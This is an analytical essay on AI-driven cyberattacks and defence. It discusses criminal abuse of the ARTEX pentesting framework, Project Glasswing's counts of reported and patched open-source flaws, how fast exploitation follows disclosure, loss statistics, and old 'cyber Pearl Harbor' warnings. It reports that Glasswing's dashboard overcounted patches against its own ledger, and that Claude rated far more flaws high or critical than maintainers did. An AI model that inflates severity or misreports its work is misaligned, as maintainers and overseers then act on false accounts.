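As in AISI's tests, though, faster attacks leave a security team less time to respond. *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the FBI found some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. Faster attacks do less to weaken defenses that are in place before an attack begins, such as changing old keys and patching known flaws.

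### How many flaws Project Glasswing has fixed

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026) preserves the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
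| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled between the two dates, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported about 150 new flaws a week while maintainers patched about 23. Some maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down.

The true backlog may be smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms, and it may miss repairs that maintainers don't announce. But it may also overcount repairs. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the company's dashboard with its detailed ledger about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers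 had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat his comparison.

Organizations with paid staff have done much better at fixing flaws than volunteer projects. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies were repairing their own code, while most open-source projects depend on volunteers. This suggests that the flaws can be repaired and that more paid maintainers could reduce the backlog.

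Anthropic keeps the details of unpatched flaws private at first, but this protects users only until attackers' models can find the same flaws.

### From disclosure to exploitation

Once a flaw is public, attackers often move faster than defenders. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), CISA named AI in a directive as one factor shortening the time between disclosure and exploitation. Soon after the directive, attackers exploited a flaw in a security product within 24 hours after someone published a working demonstration.

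For flaws with a public demonstration, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike (2026) observed in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. By comparison, Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in devices such as firewalls, and fully repaired only 54% of those flaws during the year.

The 88% is a share of exploited flaws only, so it does not mean that attackers exploit most flaws within two days. If 1,000 flaws have public demonstrations and attackers exploit 50 of them, 44 within 48 hours, those 44 are 88% of the exploited flaws but only 4.4% of the total. Organizations therefore need to identify the few flaws that attackers are likely to use and repair those very quickly, but they do not have to repair everything in two days.

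### Losses, claims and outages

If attack were unstoppable, losses should rise much faster than online activity, and well-defended organizations should suffer nearly as often as poorly defended ones. Losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose quickly, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and about $21 billion in 2025. But fraud, such as fake investments, accounted for more than four-fifths of the 2024 total. AI can make fraud more convincing, but fraud losses don't show that hackers can defeat any network.

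Ransomware data are a better measure of break-ins. The research company Chainalysis estimated that victims worldwide paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and roughly $820 million in 2025, even though the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by about half in 2025. Payments may have fallen because more victims had backups or refused to pay. The American insurer Coalition reported that its customers made claims 7% less often in 2024 than in 2023.

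These figures count against the claim that defense had become hopeless by 2025, but they are too old to test that claim for late 2026. Criminals began using ARTEX around August 2026, and most yearly totals for 2026 will not appear until 2027. A single event could also distort those totals. NDTV Profit reports that the FBI has blamed North Korea for a record $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, an amount equal to more than a quarter of what Americans reported losing in 2025.

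Outages are also hard to interpret. One of the largest in recent years involved no attacker. It came in July 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### What the counts miss

Some victims never learn that anyone broke in, many others never report the attack, and those who do report it often leave out most of the cost. The FBI recorded only about $12 million in ransomware losses for 2024, partly because its figure excludes lost business and repairs. Undetected and unreported attacks make the totals too low, but they distort the trend only if their share of all attacks changes.

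That share may have changed in the autumn of 2026. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October. Use of ARTEX was spreading, but CrowdStrike had also just learned to recognize it. If the company had detected 20% of these attacks in one month and 40% in the next, its count would have doubled without any increase in attacks. Like other security vendors, CrowdStrike has a reason to publicize a rising count.

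The evidence that AI attacks are noisy has a similar weakness, because investigators can study only the attacks they notice. ARTEX often leaves its own name in files and accounts. Sophos warns that proving attackers used AI "remains operationally difficult". It could prove this in one case only because the attackers had left their software on a device that Sophos could examine. Attackers who use AI quietly may be missing from the record.

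### Thirty-five years of warnings about a digital Pearl Harbor

In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 2012 Leon Panetta, the American defense secretary, warned that a "cyber Pearl Harbor" could derail trains, poison water supplies and shut down the power grid across much of the country. No cyberattack has yet done damage on that scale, though hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours in 2015. American officials estimated that the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused $10 billion in damage worldwide.

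Sean Lawson, who wrote the Mercatus Center's study of cyber-doom warnings, argued that they also misjudge how people respond to disaster. He drew on research on blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities, which found that people rarely panic and that societies usually recover. On this view, even a successful attack on the power grid would be less likely to cause social collapse than the warnings assume.

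People who worry about AI can reply that past predictions about cyberattacks may have failed for reasons that don't apply to a new technology. Earlier attackers needed rare skills to damage a power grid, and if AI supplies those skills, decades without a catastrophe are little reassurance. Even without AI, a long run without disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low, as it is for nuclear war. If the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack had been 2% a year since 1991, there would still have been about a 49% chance of none by 2026.

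This is a good reason not to dismiss the new warnings, but it isn't evidence that they are correct. The documented attacks of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved theft and spying with familiar methods. Meyers, whose company gains from alarm, told Korean reporters that organizations can still detect and stop such attacks if they monitor their systems around the clock, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

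Modest forecasts have been more accurate than predictions of catastrophe. In May 2026 a Forrester consultant said the working assumption was that AI would find flaws faster than people could write patches, according to Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase* (2026). Anthropic's figures for open-source software fit that assumption so far. The same article reports speculation that the number of publicly recorded flaws could soon rise tenfold, to 480,000 a year. Such a rise would be easy to check but would be poor evidence that attackers were winning, because the number also rises when defenders search harder.
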